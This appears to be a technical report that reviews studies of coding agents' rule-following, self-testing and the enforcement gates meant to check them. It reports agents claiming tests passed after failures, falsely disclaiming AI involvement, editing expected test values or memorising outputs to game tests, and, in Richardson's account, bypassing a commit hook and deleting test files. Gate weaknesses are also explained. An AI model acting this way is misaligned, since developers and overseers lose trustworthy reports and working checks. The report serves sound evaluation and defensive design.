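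The researchers ran four models in two harnesses on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each agent had to fix the issue, commit the change and describe it for the project's maintainers. In one condition, the researchers gave the agent the web address of the project's rules and told it to consult them first. In the other, they gave it the rules in a local file and told it to read that file.

Giving agents the rules helped only modestly. In runs that solved the issue, the average number of broken rules fell from 7.7 to 6.6, out of about 22.6 that applied. Over all runs, average compliance rose from 55.7% to 64.4% in one harness and from 58.2% to 67.0% in the other. These percentages exclude rules that the programs couldn't decide, so they don't match the counts exactly. The share of issues solved fell by less than one percentage point in both harnesses.

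Although the prompt told agents to look up the rules, they tried in only 28.9% of runs when they had to fetch them, and obtained any of the text in 12.6%. When the rules were in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. The number of violations fell by only about a seventh, so most violations must have a cause other than agents not reading the rules.

The effect varied with the type of rule. The table gives average compliance in mini-SWE-agent, the simpler of the two harnesses.

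| Type of rule | Web address only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Commit conventions | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Code quality | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 15.3% | 26.6% |
| Tests and test style | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| Language and framework style | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Compliance improved most for commit conventions, which are easy to follow but hard to guess. For example, Django's convention is to write the first line in the past tense, ending in a full stop, and many other projects do the opposite. Agents already followed most language style rules without reading them, probably because those rules match the code they learned from.

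The small improvement for tests is harder to interpret. This category includes rules about how to name and write tests as well as when to run them. In the first condition, the programs could evaluate only 64% of the applicable test rules and 27% of the code-quality rules, because many of the others required a test run or a type checker in the project's full environment. The benchmark therefore has its largest gaps in the rules most directly related to checks.

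Truong and colleagues found that 50.3% of the violations in solved runs were visible only in the record of the agent's actions. One example is committing a change without first running the test suite. A reviewer who reads only the finished patch would miss these violations, as would the hidden tests that grade SWE-bench.

### Leaving out a prescribed self-audit

The tasks in both benchmarks are fairly contained. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build whole applications from design files, which gave them many more chances to skip a step. It tested 14 combinations of model and harness on ten web applications and eight Android applications.

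The prompt required agents to study each page's screenshot, structure file and written description before building it, and to compare the page with them afterwards. This page-by-page self-audit was missing from 73.0% of runs. In 44.5% of runs, agents never opened the screenshots. That rate was 71.1% for Codex, even though it can read images, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor.

Agents were much better at following instructions about which technology to use than instructions to audit their own work. In a separate set of runs, agents using GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 built with the specified web framework 88.3% of the time. An agent has to choose some framework to build the application, but it can skip a self-audit and still deliver something.

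Agents did check some of their work, even though the self-audit was missing. They mostly built first and checked near the end, when a mistake might already have spread to many pages. Checks made up at most 2.6% of their actions in the first fifth of a run and between 20.0% and 41.6% in the last fifth, depending on the harness.

Among the harnesses, Codex followed an edit immediately with a check 37.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code and 7.5% for Cursor. The last two figures fall within the range of 6.2% to 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues found, although the two studies counted differently. Codex was also among the most likely to ignore the screenshots, so a single measure of how carefully an agent checks its work can be misleading.

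In an audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the finished web applications contained at least one control that didn't respond when the evaluator tried it. The prescribed self-audit might have missed these faults, because a button that doesn't work can look exactly like the one in the design.

### Reporting a check that failed or never ran

A developer can run the test suite if the agent admits skipping it, but has less reason to check if the agent says that all tests pass. The agent might say this after a test failed or without running the tests, and the developer would read the same message in either case.

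Guo and colleagues found that in 8.3% of runs, an agent claimed a check had passed after it had failed. They also flagged incomplete verification in 27.2% of runs. In one run, an agent building a job board wrote a series of checks that would stop at the first error. The checks stopped because the computer didn't have `wget`, a program for downloading web pages, but the agent's closing message reported that the login and page checks had succeeded.

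This could be a careless summary of what the agent had meant to do or an attempt to deceive, and the record of its actions doesn't show which. The prompt may also have encouraged it. According to the prompt, no user was available, a run that ended with a question would count as a failure, and the only valid way to finish was with a working application. An agent that couldn't complete its checks had no clearly acceptable way to say so. The researchers varied the design materials and the choice of framework, but not this wording, so its effect is unknown.

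Yang and colleagues also found agents that wrote "all tests pass" when the record contained no matching check. They counted these runs as violations but gave no separate rate for them. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek also sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box to say that no AI had been involved. Feedback raised GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of truthful disclosure to only 55%, because the model often added a disclosure that named the wrong company.

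Longer conversations give an agent more opportunities to mislead. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 16 programming scenarios with a user simulated by a language model. Each agent had 32 sessions, facing every scenario once with a relaxed user and once with an irritable one. Other language models then reviewed the full record of each session.

Seven of the 32 reviews for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged unreliable checking or reporting. The model wrote in some final reports that the tests were green (had passed), although the record listed failures in a formatting check and a check of the project's build rules. Such a claim could be literally true if the tests themselves had passed, but it would still mislead a developer who took "green" to mean that the change was ready to merge.

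Transluce reported in August 2026 that agents had severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the roughly 8,600 real sessions it examined, or about 170 sessions. At that rate, a team running 50 sessions a day would expect about one such session a day.

The rates of 8.3%, seven in 32 and 2% can't be combined into a single estimate. Guo and colleagues counted claims that contradicted a failed check, in long unattended runs where much could go wrong. Podivilov and colleagues counted a broader group of problems with checking and reporting. They used language models as judges, which they had compared with human reviewers only in small, informal trials. Transluce counted only severe cases, in real sessions that may often have given the agent little to misreport.

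The rates also depend on how often checks fail. Suppose that ten of 100 sessions end with a failing test and the agent hides the failure in two of them. The agent has misreported the result in 2% of all sessions, but in 20% of those with a failing test. A developer deciding whether to trust an "all tests pass" message needs a rate that none of the three figures gives, which is the share of sessions ending with that message that had a failing or missing check.

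### Why agents skip checks

Agents break rules partly because they haven't seen them. In direct tests, agents rarely looked for rules, and they followed commit conventions and disclosure rules more often once they had them. But in Yang and colleagues' small samples, showing agents the rule did little to improve compliance with required checks.

Missing tools are an obstacle in some runs, as the job board shows, but that is a single case. Neither missing tools nor a lack of skill can explain why GPT-5.3-Codex skipped its checks, because it was able to run them every time a message pointed out the omission.

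A long context might also make an agent overlook an instruction. Anthropic warns its users about this, but none of these studies isolated the effect. Voria and colleagues examined context files with a median length of 638 words and a maximum of more than 16,000, but they compared compliance by type of instruction and by agent, not by length. One project in Truong and colleagues' benchmark had 167 rules. That might help explain why agents broke so many rules after opening the file, but the researchers didn't test whether a shorter list would work better.

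Instructions can also compete, as when a user asks for a bug fix and a separate file requires several steps the user hasn't mentioned. Yang and colleagues argue that agents treat the task as their only input. This fits their results for projects that ban AI contributions, where an agent can't obey both the user and the rule. It is less convincing for tests, because an agent can both fix the bug and run the suite. To measure the effect, a researcher could keep the rule the same and vary how strongly the user presses for a quick result.

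Another possibility is that training rewards apparent success. If a model is rewarded only when its finished code passes the grader's tests, it gains nothing from following a project's other rules or reporting that a check failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that coding agents may never have been rewarded for stopping, and propose testing this by training a model with a reward for compliance, which none of these studies has done.

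This theory explains skipped tests less well than it explains false reports and unwillingness to withdraw work. Tests often help an agent produce code that passes, so a reward for passing should encourage the agent to run them. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern. It never withdrew a contribution after feedback, and it had the highest rate of running required checks without steering.

Habit fits the evidence best, although this doesn't explain where the habits come from. It would explain why quoting a rule barely changed how often each model ran its checks, why agents followed familiar style rules without reading them, and why most instructions in real projects had compliance rates of 0% or 100%. It also means a team can't tell from its context file whether an agent runs the tests. The team can find out by using records of past sessions to count how often the agent ran the full suite before it finished.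 It would need to count again after each change of model, since two models in the same harness can have very different habits.

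## What does a passing check show about the code?

A passing check shows that one version of the code gave the expected results on the cases tested. It doesn't show that those cases would expose a fault or that the expected results were right. When an agent chooses the cases itself, a pass can be very weak evidence that the code works. In a benchmark of ten recent agents, described below, 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

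The shop's importer test with "05/05/2026" passes every time it runs, even though the importer is broken, so neither good habits nor a gate solves this problem.

### How well self-tests predict hidden tests

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides 73 features from the histories of 53 software projects into two to ten stages each, 263 in all. In one task, the agent first had to write a function that starts a run, then one that also waits for the run to finish, and then add support for files. The agent received one written specification at a time and built each stage on its own earlier code. It could write and run any tests it chose. After each stage the researchers ran hidden tests but never told the agent the results.

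Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their last test passing. The table shows how often their work then passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

| Stages | All | Ending on a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Stages after a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Stages after a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The result of the previous stage predicted whether an agent would pass the next one far better than the agent's own tests did. An agent that had built a stage wrongly usually failed the next one too, and in 94.9% of such cases it never noticed the earlier error. Its new tests rarely covered earlier stages, so they could pass even when the code from those stages was wrong.

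Stages that ended on a failing self-test still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, 7.5 points less than those that ended on a passing one. Even that small difference could be misleading, because both a passing self-test and correct code are more likely on an easy stage. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same task, using the 161 stages on which some agents ended with a passing self-test and others with a failing one. With every stage weighted equally, the average hidden pass rate was 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

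This comparison controls for the difficulty of the request and its hidden tests, but not for the state of the code each agent had written earlier or for the agent itself. A stronger model may also be more likely to finish with its tests passing. The remaining five points therefore don't cleanly measure what a passing self-test adds. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the benchmark, the pooled rates were 68.6% and 68.1%.

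Running the tests may still have been useful. Agents tend to keep working until their tests pass and then stop, so the last result mostly reflects the decision to stop. A test that failed earlier may have led to a valuable repair, but the comparison doesn't measure that benefit.

Failing self-tests were uninformative for a different reason. Agents ended 367 stages with a failing self-test, and in 321 of these they declared the failure unrelated to their work or older than it. They were probably right in some cases, since many of these stages passed the hidden tests. Running the same test on the stage's starting code would have shown whether the failure was new, but agents did this in only 23 of the 321 stages. Even an old failure could be the agent's fault, because after the first stage the starting code included its earlier work.

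The tests' coverage mattered more than whether they passed. When an agent's checks covered every requirement in the specification, its work passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. Within the same stage, the difference was 12 points. Agents that test more thoroughly may also write better code, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the tests. The researchers relied on language models to classify the agents' tests, though one of the researchers agreed with the models' coverage labels in 89% of a sample.

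Even when the self-tests exercised every requirement, 45% of these stages failed the hidden tests. One author examined 60 such failures, in which the self-tests had passed and no earlier stage had caused the failure, to check whether the hidden tests required something the agent couldn't have known. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the expected behaviour, and in the other 26 it followed from the specifications or the existing code. The agents had either written tests for the right behaviour with the wrong expected result or left out the relevant case.

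### How a passing test misses the fault

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested six models on 17 tasks from finite element analysis, in which engineers divide an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends or stretches. A wrong program in this field can run without errors and produce plausible numbers. Each model attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses. The models submitted code in 926 of 1,020 runs, and 249 of those submissions were wrong.

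The researchers had language models read the full record of each wrong submission and classify the weaknesses in the agent's checks. The models could identify several weaknesses for one submission.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests leave out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| General properties treated as proof | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric, as it should be, but the results were still wrong |
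| Code and test share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| Agent changes the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty output |
| Agent edits the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests passed, and the new version gave a negative accumulated strain |
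| Test is too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected answer, so a result of zero would pass |

These are shares of wrong submissions only. Agents that submitted correct code may have had equally narrow tests and better luck, so the table doesn't show how much each weakness raises the risk of a fault. The classification is also uncertain, because the three models that labeled each case gave identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249. A fourth model decided the rest.

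Narrow coverage is the most familiar weakness, and more tests can fix it if they add different cases. An error shared by the code and its tests is harder to remove. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly assumes that the American bank also writes the day first. It changes the importer to match and writes a test that expects 3 April, rather than 4 March, from "03/04/2026". The test passes, and so will any others the agent bases on the same assumption. Running them on a CI server won't expose the mistake, because the expected date is itself wrong.

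An agent can also choose test cases that only confirm what it has built. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this when they asked agents to write checkers, which are programs that judge other agents' work. Each checker had to accept every correct solution to a task and reject incorrect ones. For one Django bug, a correct fix could edit either `query.py` or `__init__.py`, but an agent wrote a checker that treated `__init__.py` as off limits. The agent then tried the checker on a correct fix in `query.py` and on an incorrect fix. After some repairs, the checker accepted the first and rejected the second, and the agent treated it as good enough.

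Neither test could have exposed the mistake, and testing more fixes in `query.py` wouldn't have helped. Correct ones would have passed and incorrect ones would have failed, however the checker handled `__init__.py`. To find the mistake, the agent needed to test a correct solution that broke its own unstated rule. Yin and colleagues call this pattern confirmatory self-testing. They examined 16 faulty checkers, and eight fit the pattern. Because they chose the checkers to explain known failures, the sample illustrates how the pattern happens but can't be used to estimate how often. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its checker without ever getting it to accept a correct solution.

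Used as a gate, the Django checker would have blocked correct changes. Across 222 tasks and 19 models, agent-written checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of bad solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of good ones. In the records the researchers analysed, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. A team could detect such a checker by running it on one change known to be correct.

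Human-written checks can have the opposite fault. Yin and colleagues had planned to include 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench but removed them all after an audit. In 35 of them, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. GitHub's merge rules also count a skipped check as a pass, so a pass can be recorded when nothing ran.

Even if a test has no flaws, a passing result may not apply to the submitted code, because the agent can edit the code after testing it. Hamdi and colleagues found 15 such cases, 14 of them in a harness that had a gate against untested work. The gate accepted a submission only if the agent had run some code and the latest run had ended without an error, but it never compared the submitted code with the code that had run.

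### Code fitted to the visible tests

An agent that can see the tests may write code that suits them better than it suits the task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 tasks to measure the difference. Agents had to write whole programs from a specification, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, and required nothing that the specification didn't already require. The researchers' own version of each program passed both sets. Their measure is simple:

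gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model or harness they used, but the gap varied much more. It shrank with more capable models but never disappeared, and it grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it increased by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only part of the variation.

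| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database whose features didn't work together | 100% | 35% |
| Genuine but incomplete C compiler | 53% | 43% |
| "Compiler" that stored the expected outputs | 97% | 0% |

The database had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but a query that grouped rows by a column from a joined table failed, because the grouping code couldn't find the column.

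The third program, about 2,900 lines long, returned memorised answers for the visible test programs and could compile nothing else. The same run had earlier produced the genuine compiler, at about 7,900 lines. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and kept the memorised answers. A gate requiring 90% of the visible tests to pass would have had the same result.

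Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving its purpose. The term implies more intent than most of their cases show. Deliberate shortcuts like the memorised outputs were rare, and programs like the database were much more common. The hidden tests are also harder by design, so an honest programmer who wasn't skilled enough to finish the task would also show a gap. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to accept the code, since the visible tests pass either way.

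More thorough visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacked the feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for the agent.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a less obvious way for code to fit its tests. They asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers could put into their own applications. A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the 222 tests ran on a small demonstration page. Some agents had no access to the tests and had to check their work in their own way. The others could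 run the tests and see each test's name and result, but couldn't read its code.

| Model | Tests passed without access | Tests passed with access | Runs with access that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 222 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 161–222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access, all six runs produced a real library with some behaviour missing. The agents had tested the internal logic but never tried the table in a browser, where the missing behaviour would have shown. With access, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11, the agent had put some of the main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the matching library code was unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the unused library code for resizing columns in one run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did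 the same in a run whose page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

In the remaining run with access, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, scored 161 and delivered a real library, which supports this explanation. The instructions asked for reusable parts throughout, and in half of the runs with access they also said the tests were an aid, not the goal. GPT-5.5 still bypassed the library in two of those three runs, while Claude did so only when that warning was absent. With one task and 18 runs, Ma and colleagues can show that this happens but not how common it is.

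Feedback from the tests raised the number of correct behaviours to nearly the maximum. But the tests measured how the page behaved, while the user had asked for a library, and the agents improved the page's behaviour at the expense of the library.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, consider more than whether a patch passes the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The reviewers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

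METR adjusted the approval rates because reviewers don't always agree with one another or with their past decisions. When METR gave the reviewers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, they approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 points below the benchmark scores.

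Maintainers rejected some patches that were fine as far as a user could tell, for reasons a test suite isn't meant to detect, such as untidy code and disregard for the project's conventions. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported bug. METR doesn't give a single overall breakdown of these reasons, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR describing basic functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

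The models were older, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the proportion may not hold for current agents. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier. The 50% figure is evidence that many patches can pass tests without being ready to merge, but it is a poor estimate of the proportion today.

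### What enforcement adds to a weak check

Enforcing a weak check guarantees only that the code passed that check. Suppose Wang and colleagues' harness had accepted a stage only if the agent's last self-test passed. Based on their figures, it would have accepted about 74 of every 100 stages, and 35 of those would have failed the hidden tests. It would have refused the other 26, including 11 or 12 that were correct. The share of accepted stages that were correct would have risen from 50.4% to 52.7%.

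This calculation assumes that the gate would not have changed the agents' behavior, but they would have kept working until their tests passed. Some would have repaired the code, and others might have changed the tests, as Kimi K3 did when its expected value did not match its output.

Feedback from a weak check is similarly limited. The agent takes a pass as a signal that it can stop, so if a test misses a fault, the agent may stop before finding it. Knowing that the agent ran its tests faithfully and reported the results honestly doesn't help the developer in that case.

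### Making a pass more informative

The most direct remedy for code fitted to the tests is to withhold some tests until the agent has finished. The hidden tests immediately exposed the memorised outputs. Hiding only the test code isn't enough, because each reported failure gives the agent another hint about what the tests measure. The agents that bypassed the library had seen only test names and results, but they could run the tests as often as they liked.

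A team therefore has to choose what each test is for. A test whose results go back to the agent is useful feedback, but it gradually becomes weaker evidence about the finished work. The team could give the agent one set of tests to work with and keep another for acceptance, preferably one that combines features as users do. If the agent sees a failure from the acceptance set and repairs it, that test becomes part of the working set, and the team needs a new acceptance test.

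If a test was written before the change, nobody can have copied its expected result from the new code's output. The agent also has less room to choose cases that suit its solution. If it can't edit the test afterwards, it can't change the expected result to match its code. But the test can still be wrong if whoever wrote it misread the bug report.

A different author can help with that if they work from the requirements rather than the agent's explanation of them. Tao and colleagues compared test sources and found that the author also has to be good at writing tests, a separate skill from writing code. Hamdi and colleagues tested 15 models without letting them run anything. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs (87.1% of attempts), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote slightly fewer correct programs (82.4%) but much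 better tests (82.6%).

The researchers then paired these two models so that one wrote the program, while the other wrote tests from the task description and decided when to submit. The tester saw neither the program's source code nor the first model's reasoning. In one run, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly, which would have satisfied many engineers. Astra then tried other shapes and loads, and the program failed seven of Astra's 15 tests. Fable found two errors, and its third version passed the benchmark's tests and all of Astra's, which by then numbered 27.

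When Astra programmed and Fable tested, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. Alone and without running any code, Astra reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. Part of the gain surely came from being able to run and revise the program, but the researchers didn't test either model alone with that ability. The pairs also submitted wrong programs in 16 of 170 runs, so a separate tester can still miss a fault or misread the task the same way the programmer did.

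A team can also test the test by running it on code known to be faulty and code known to be correct, as Tao and colleagues did. If the team deliberately put the day first in the shop's importer, a test using "05/05/2026" would still pass, showing in a few seconds that the date is useless to check. Any project that has fixed bugs has material for this in the code from before and after each fix.

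## How does a blocking gate work, and how does it fail?

A blocking gate works only if the agent can't avoid the check, change it or pass it with empty evidence. Even then, the gate can delay or block correct changes if the check is slow, unreliable or broken.

Suppose the web shop's importer test uses "03/25/2026", so it catches the fault. The shop can enforce its checks at three points: before the agent edits a file, when the agent tries to finish, and when someone tries to merge the change.

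### Before an action: a hook that refuses an edit

An agent that can edit the importer's test can make it pass, so the shop first protects its tests folder. Claude Code has a hook event called PreToolUse, which occurs after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes what happens:

1. The model asks to edit `test_importer.py`. Claude Code looks for hooks that the shop has set for its editing tools.
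2. Claude Code starts the shop's script and passes it the details of the request, including the tool's name, the full path of the file and the proposed edit.
3. The script compares the path with a list of protected folders. To refuse the edit, it writes a reason and ends with exit code 2. (It can also return a structured "deny" decision.)
4. Claude Code cancels the edit and gives the model the reason as an error message, so the agent can try something else.

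Programs conventionally report failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code normally treats a 1 as a fault in the hook and lets the action go ahead. It does the same if the script crashes, times out or doesn't exist. A typo in the script's path therefore disables the gate, and the only sign is an error notice in the transcript. Since version 2.1.295, developers can choose to have these failures block the action.

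The hook also runs only for the tools the shop lists. If the shop lists only the editing tools, the hook won't run when the agent changes a file through a shell command. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* suggests adding a hook that scans the project's files at the end of each turn. OpenAI's *Hooks*, which documents a similar feature in Codex, calls it a guardrail rather than a "complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

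Hooks are stored in settings files, so anyone who can edit those files, which may include the agent, can remove a hook. One setting turns all hooks off. An administrator can prevent this with managed settings, which a user's own settings can't override. A hook's refusal holds even when the user has turned off permission prompts. However, on a machine with no managed settings and no team or enterprise login, a kind of plugin called a mod can approve an action that a hook refused.

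Codex requires a user to review each hook before it runs, and to review it again if its definition changes. This prevents an agent from quietly replacing a strict hook with a lenient one, but Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it.

### At the finish: a hook that keeps the session open

Claude Code runs a Stop hook when Claude finishes responding. The hook's script receives Claude's last message, a list of background tasks and a marker showing whether a Stop hook has already kept this turn going. Claude might wrongly say in the message that all tests pass, so the script should run the suite itself. If the importer's test fails, the script exits with code 2 and a reason, such as "test_importer failed: there is no month 25". Claude receives the reason to explain why it should continue.

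A script that only runs the tests and returns their exit code may not block anything, because a failing suite usually returns 1, and Claude Code lets the session end when it receives that code.

Claude Code limits consecutive blocks to eight, but the count returns to zero whenever Claude uses a tool. An agent that keeps editing the importer and failing the test can therefore be blocked well over eight times.

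The hook also runs every time Claude finishes responding, even if the task isn't complete. Suppose the agent stops to ask whether the American bank writes the month first. The suite is still failing, so the hook sends the agent back to work without an answer, and the agent may guess.

A developer can have a second model, rather than a script, give the verdict. In Claude Code, this model judges only the information passed to the hook, though an experimental version can inspect the project's files for up to 50 turns. The verdict still comes from outside the working agent, but it is less predictable than a test result. OpenHands' *Hooks* describes checks that run when another coding agent tries to finish, in a format compatible with Claude Code's.

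These hooks control when the agent stops, but they don't prevent anyone from accepting its work. In Codex, when a hook refuses to let the agent stop, Codex tells the agent to continue, using the hook's reason as a new prompt. OpenAI notes that this "doesn't reject the turn". If the agent eventually stops with the test still failing, the faulty code remains in the folder, where someone can still merge it.

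### Before merging: a required CI check

On GitHub, a programmer or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. The project's CI server tests the proposed version and reports a status, and GitHub blocks the merge until every required check has an acceptable status. The agent learns that the merge is blocked only if it looks up the result or if a person or the harness passes it on.

According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a result counts only if it applies to the latest commit in the pull request. By default, the pull request must also include the latest shared code. Suppose a colleague has added another caller of `parse_date` since the agent started. The two changes might each pass the tests but fail once combined. A project can turn off this requirement to save test runs, but it may then not find such a conflict until after the merge.

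GitHub's treatment of skipped checks can cause both false blocks and escaped faults. If GitHub skips a whole workflow (a file that defines one or more CI jobs) because the change touched no relevant files, the required check stays "pending" and blocks the merge. If a condition skips one job inside a workflow, GitHub reports that job as successful. GitHub also skips jobs that depend on a failed job, without reporting a failure for them, so a project that requires only the last job in a chain may merge a change whose tests failed. The CI provider CircleCI changed how it reports skipped jobs so that they couldn't bypass a required check (CircleCI, *GitHub App Integration*).

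Administrators are exempt from the merge rule by default and can also change it. GitHub lets any person or program with write access to the repository set a check's status. A project can prevent this by accepting the status only from a named app. GitHub's enterprise customers can pin the required workflow to a particular version of its file, so a pull request can't alter the checks it has to pass.

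### When the check itself breaks

A gate *fails open* if a broken check lets the work through, and *fails closed* if a broken check blocks it. The three gates handle broken checks differently.

| Gate | The check finds a fault | The check crashes or runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook before an action | Claude Code cancels the action | The action goes ahead, unless the developer has chosen to block it |
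| Claude Code hook at the finish | Claude continues working | The session can end |
| Required CI check on GitHub | GitHub refuses the merge | GitHub refuses the merge until the check passes |

Claude Code's hooks that run before an action can now fail closed. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks* is therefore too strong in arguing that hooks aren't really suitable for mandatory rules because they fail open. The argument still holds for hooks that run when Claude finishes, because the option to block on failure has no effect there. Anthropic's reason is that blocking at that point would send Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run.

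GitHub's merge queue tests each change together with those ahead of it. If a check doesn't report within the time limit, the queue counts it as failed, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

### A finish-time gate in pseudocode

A team can avoid the weaknesses of a finish-time hook by deciding separately whether the agent may stop and whether anyone may accept its work, as in the following design. In this design, a fingerprint is a short code calculated from the contents of a set of files, so it changes if any of them changes.

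```
CHECKS   = protected copy of the tests and their settings
LIMIT    = 3
refusals = 0

When the agent tries to finish:
    version = fingerprint of all the project's files
    result  = run CHECKS on a clean copy of that version

    If CHECKS crash or run out of time:
        run CHECKS on the code from before the task
        If they finish normally there:  result = FAIL
        Otherwise:                      result = NO VERDICT

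    Add version, fingerprint of CHECKS, result and time
        to a log that the agent cannot edit

    If result is PASS:
        end the session
    Else if result is NO VERDICT or the agent asks for help:
        end the session and alert a person
    Else:
        refusals = refusals + 1
        If refusals = LIMIT:
            end the session and alert a person
        Else:
            tell the agent which tests failed and why
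            send the agent back to work

When anyone tries to merge a version:
    If the log has a PASS for that exact version and these CHECKS:
        allow the merge
    Otherwise:
        refuse the merge
```

In the date example, the agent changes `parse_date` and tries to finish. The importer's test fails, so the gate blocks the agent and returns the message about month 25. The agent repairs the importer, the checks pass, and the log records a pass for that version. If the agent then edits another line, the fingerprint changes and the merge rule blocks the new version until the checks have run again. The gate in Hamdi and colleagues' harness had no such record, so it accepted code that agents had edited after their last test.

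The limit of three is arbitrary, but reaching it must end the session without accepting the work. The session should end the same way if the checks give no verdict or the agent needs an answer from the user.

The crash rule needs a second run, on the original code, because the agent's change may have caused the crash, for example by preventing the program from loading. If the checks run normally on the original code, the gate treats the crash as a failure and gives the agent a chance to fix it. That result can be wrong if the cause was temporary, such as a network fault that cleared between the two runs.

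### What makes a gate binding

A gate is binding only if the check runs outside the agent's control, the agent cannot edit the tests or settings, and there is no other route to acceptance.

A version-control hook on the agent's own machine doesn't meet these conditions. Git can run hooks before a commit or before a push (the step that sends commits to a shared server), but someone has to install them in each copy of the project, and whoever makes the commit can skip them.

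In his article *Claude Code*, the software architect Chris Richardson describes how the agent often explained away failing tests and committed its work anyway. He added a hook that ran all the tests before each commit and also refused the commit if any test was disabled. The agent regularly bypassed the hook, and once it deleted test files because the hook blocked it from disabling them.

Richardson then blocked the agent's direct access to Git's commit command and gave it a separate tool for committing. The agent usually tried the Git command first, failed, and switched to the tool. When the hook refused a commit, the agent now tried to fix the tests. Richardson reports that he hasn't seen it delete the hook or test code since, though he gives no counts. The hook didn't change, so blocking direct access to the commit command appears to have made the difference.

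A required CI check can meet all three conditions, but only with the right settings. An agent that uses an administrator's account may inherit its exemption from the check, so the agent needs an account with fewer rights. The shop can name a code owner for its tests folder and require that person's approval for any change there. It should also check its bypass lists, which name the accounts exempt from a rule. In an example from GitHub (2023), a trusted bot could skip the status checks but couldn't delete branches, and a coding agent on the same list could skip the checks too.

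The simplest way to test whether a gate is binding is to submit a change that should fail. Anthropic suggests a similar test for hooks that should fail closed, which is to ask Claude to run a harmless command while the hook's script is missing and confirm that Claude Code blocks it.

### Meiklejohn's permit gate

Christopher Meiklejohn uses Claude to build Zabriskie, an app where fans follow live concerts together. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate that he spent three weeks building and repairing. Every pull request had to include a permit, a file that stated the scope of the change, rated its risk and pointed to evidence such as passing tests. CI checked the permit, and the context file told agents not to treat it as "optional paperwork".

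Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. Meiklejohn doesn't list all nine separately, but the failures he describes had different causes, and only some happened because a check was optional.

| What happened | Cause | Was the safeguard optional? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acknowledged the rule, then pushed a change without a permit | The rule was only text in the context file | Yes |
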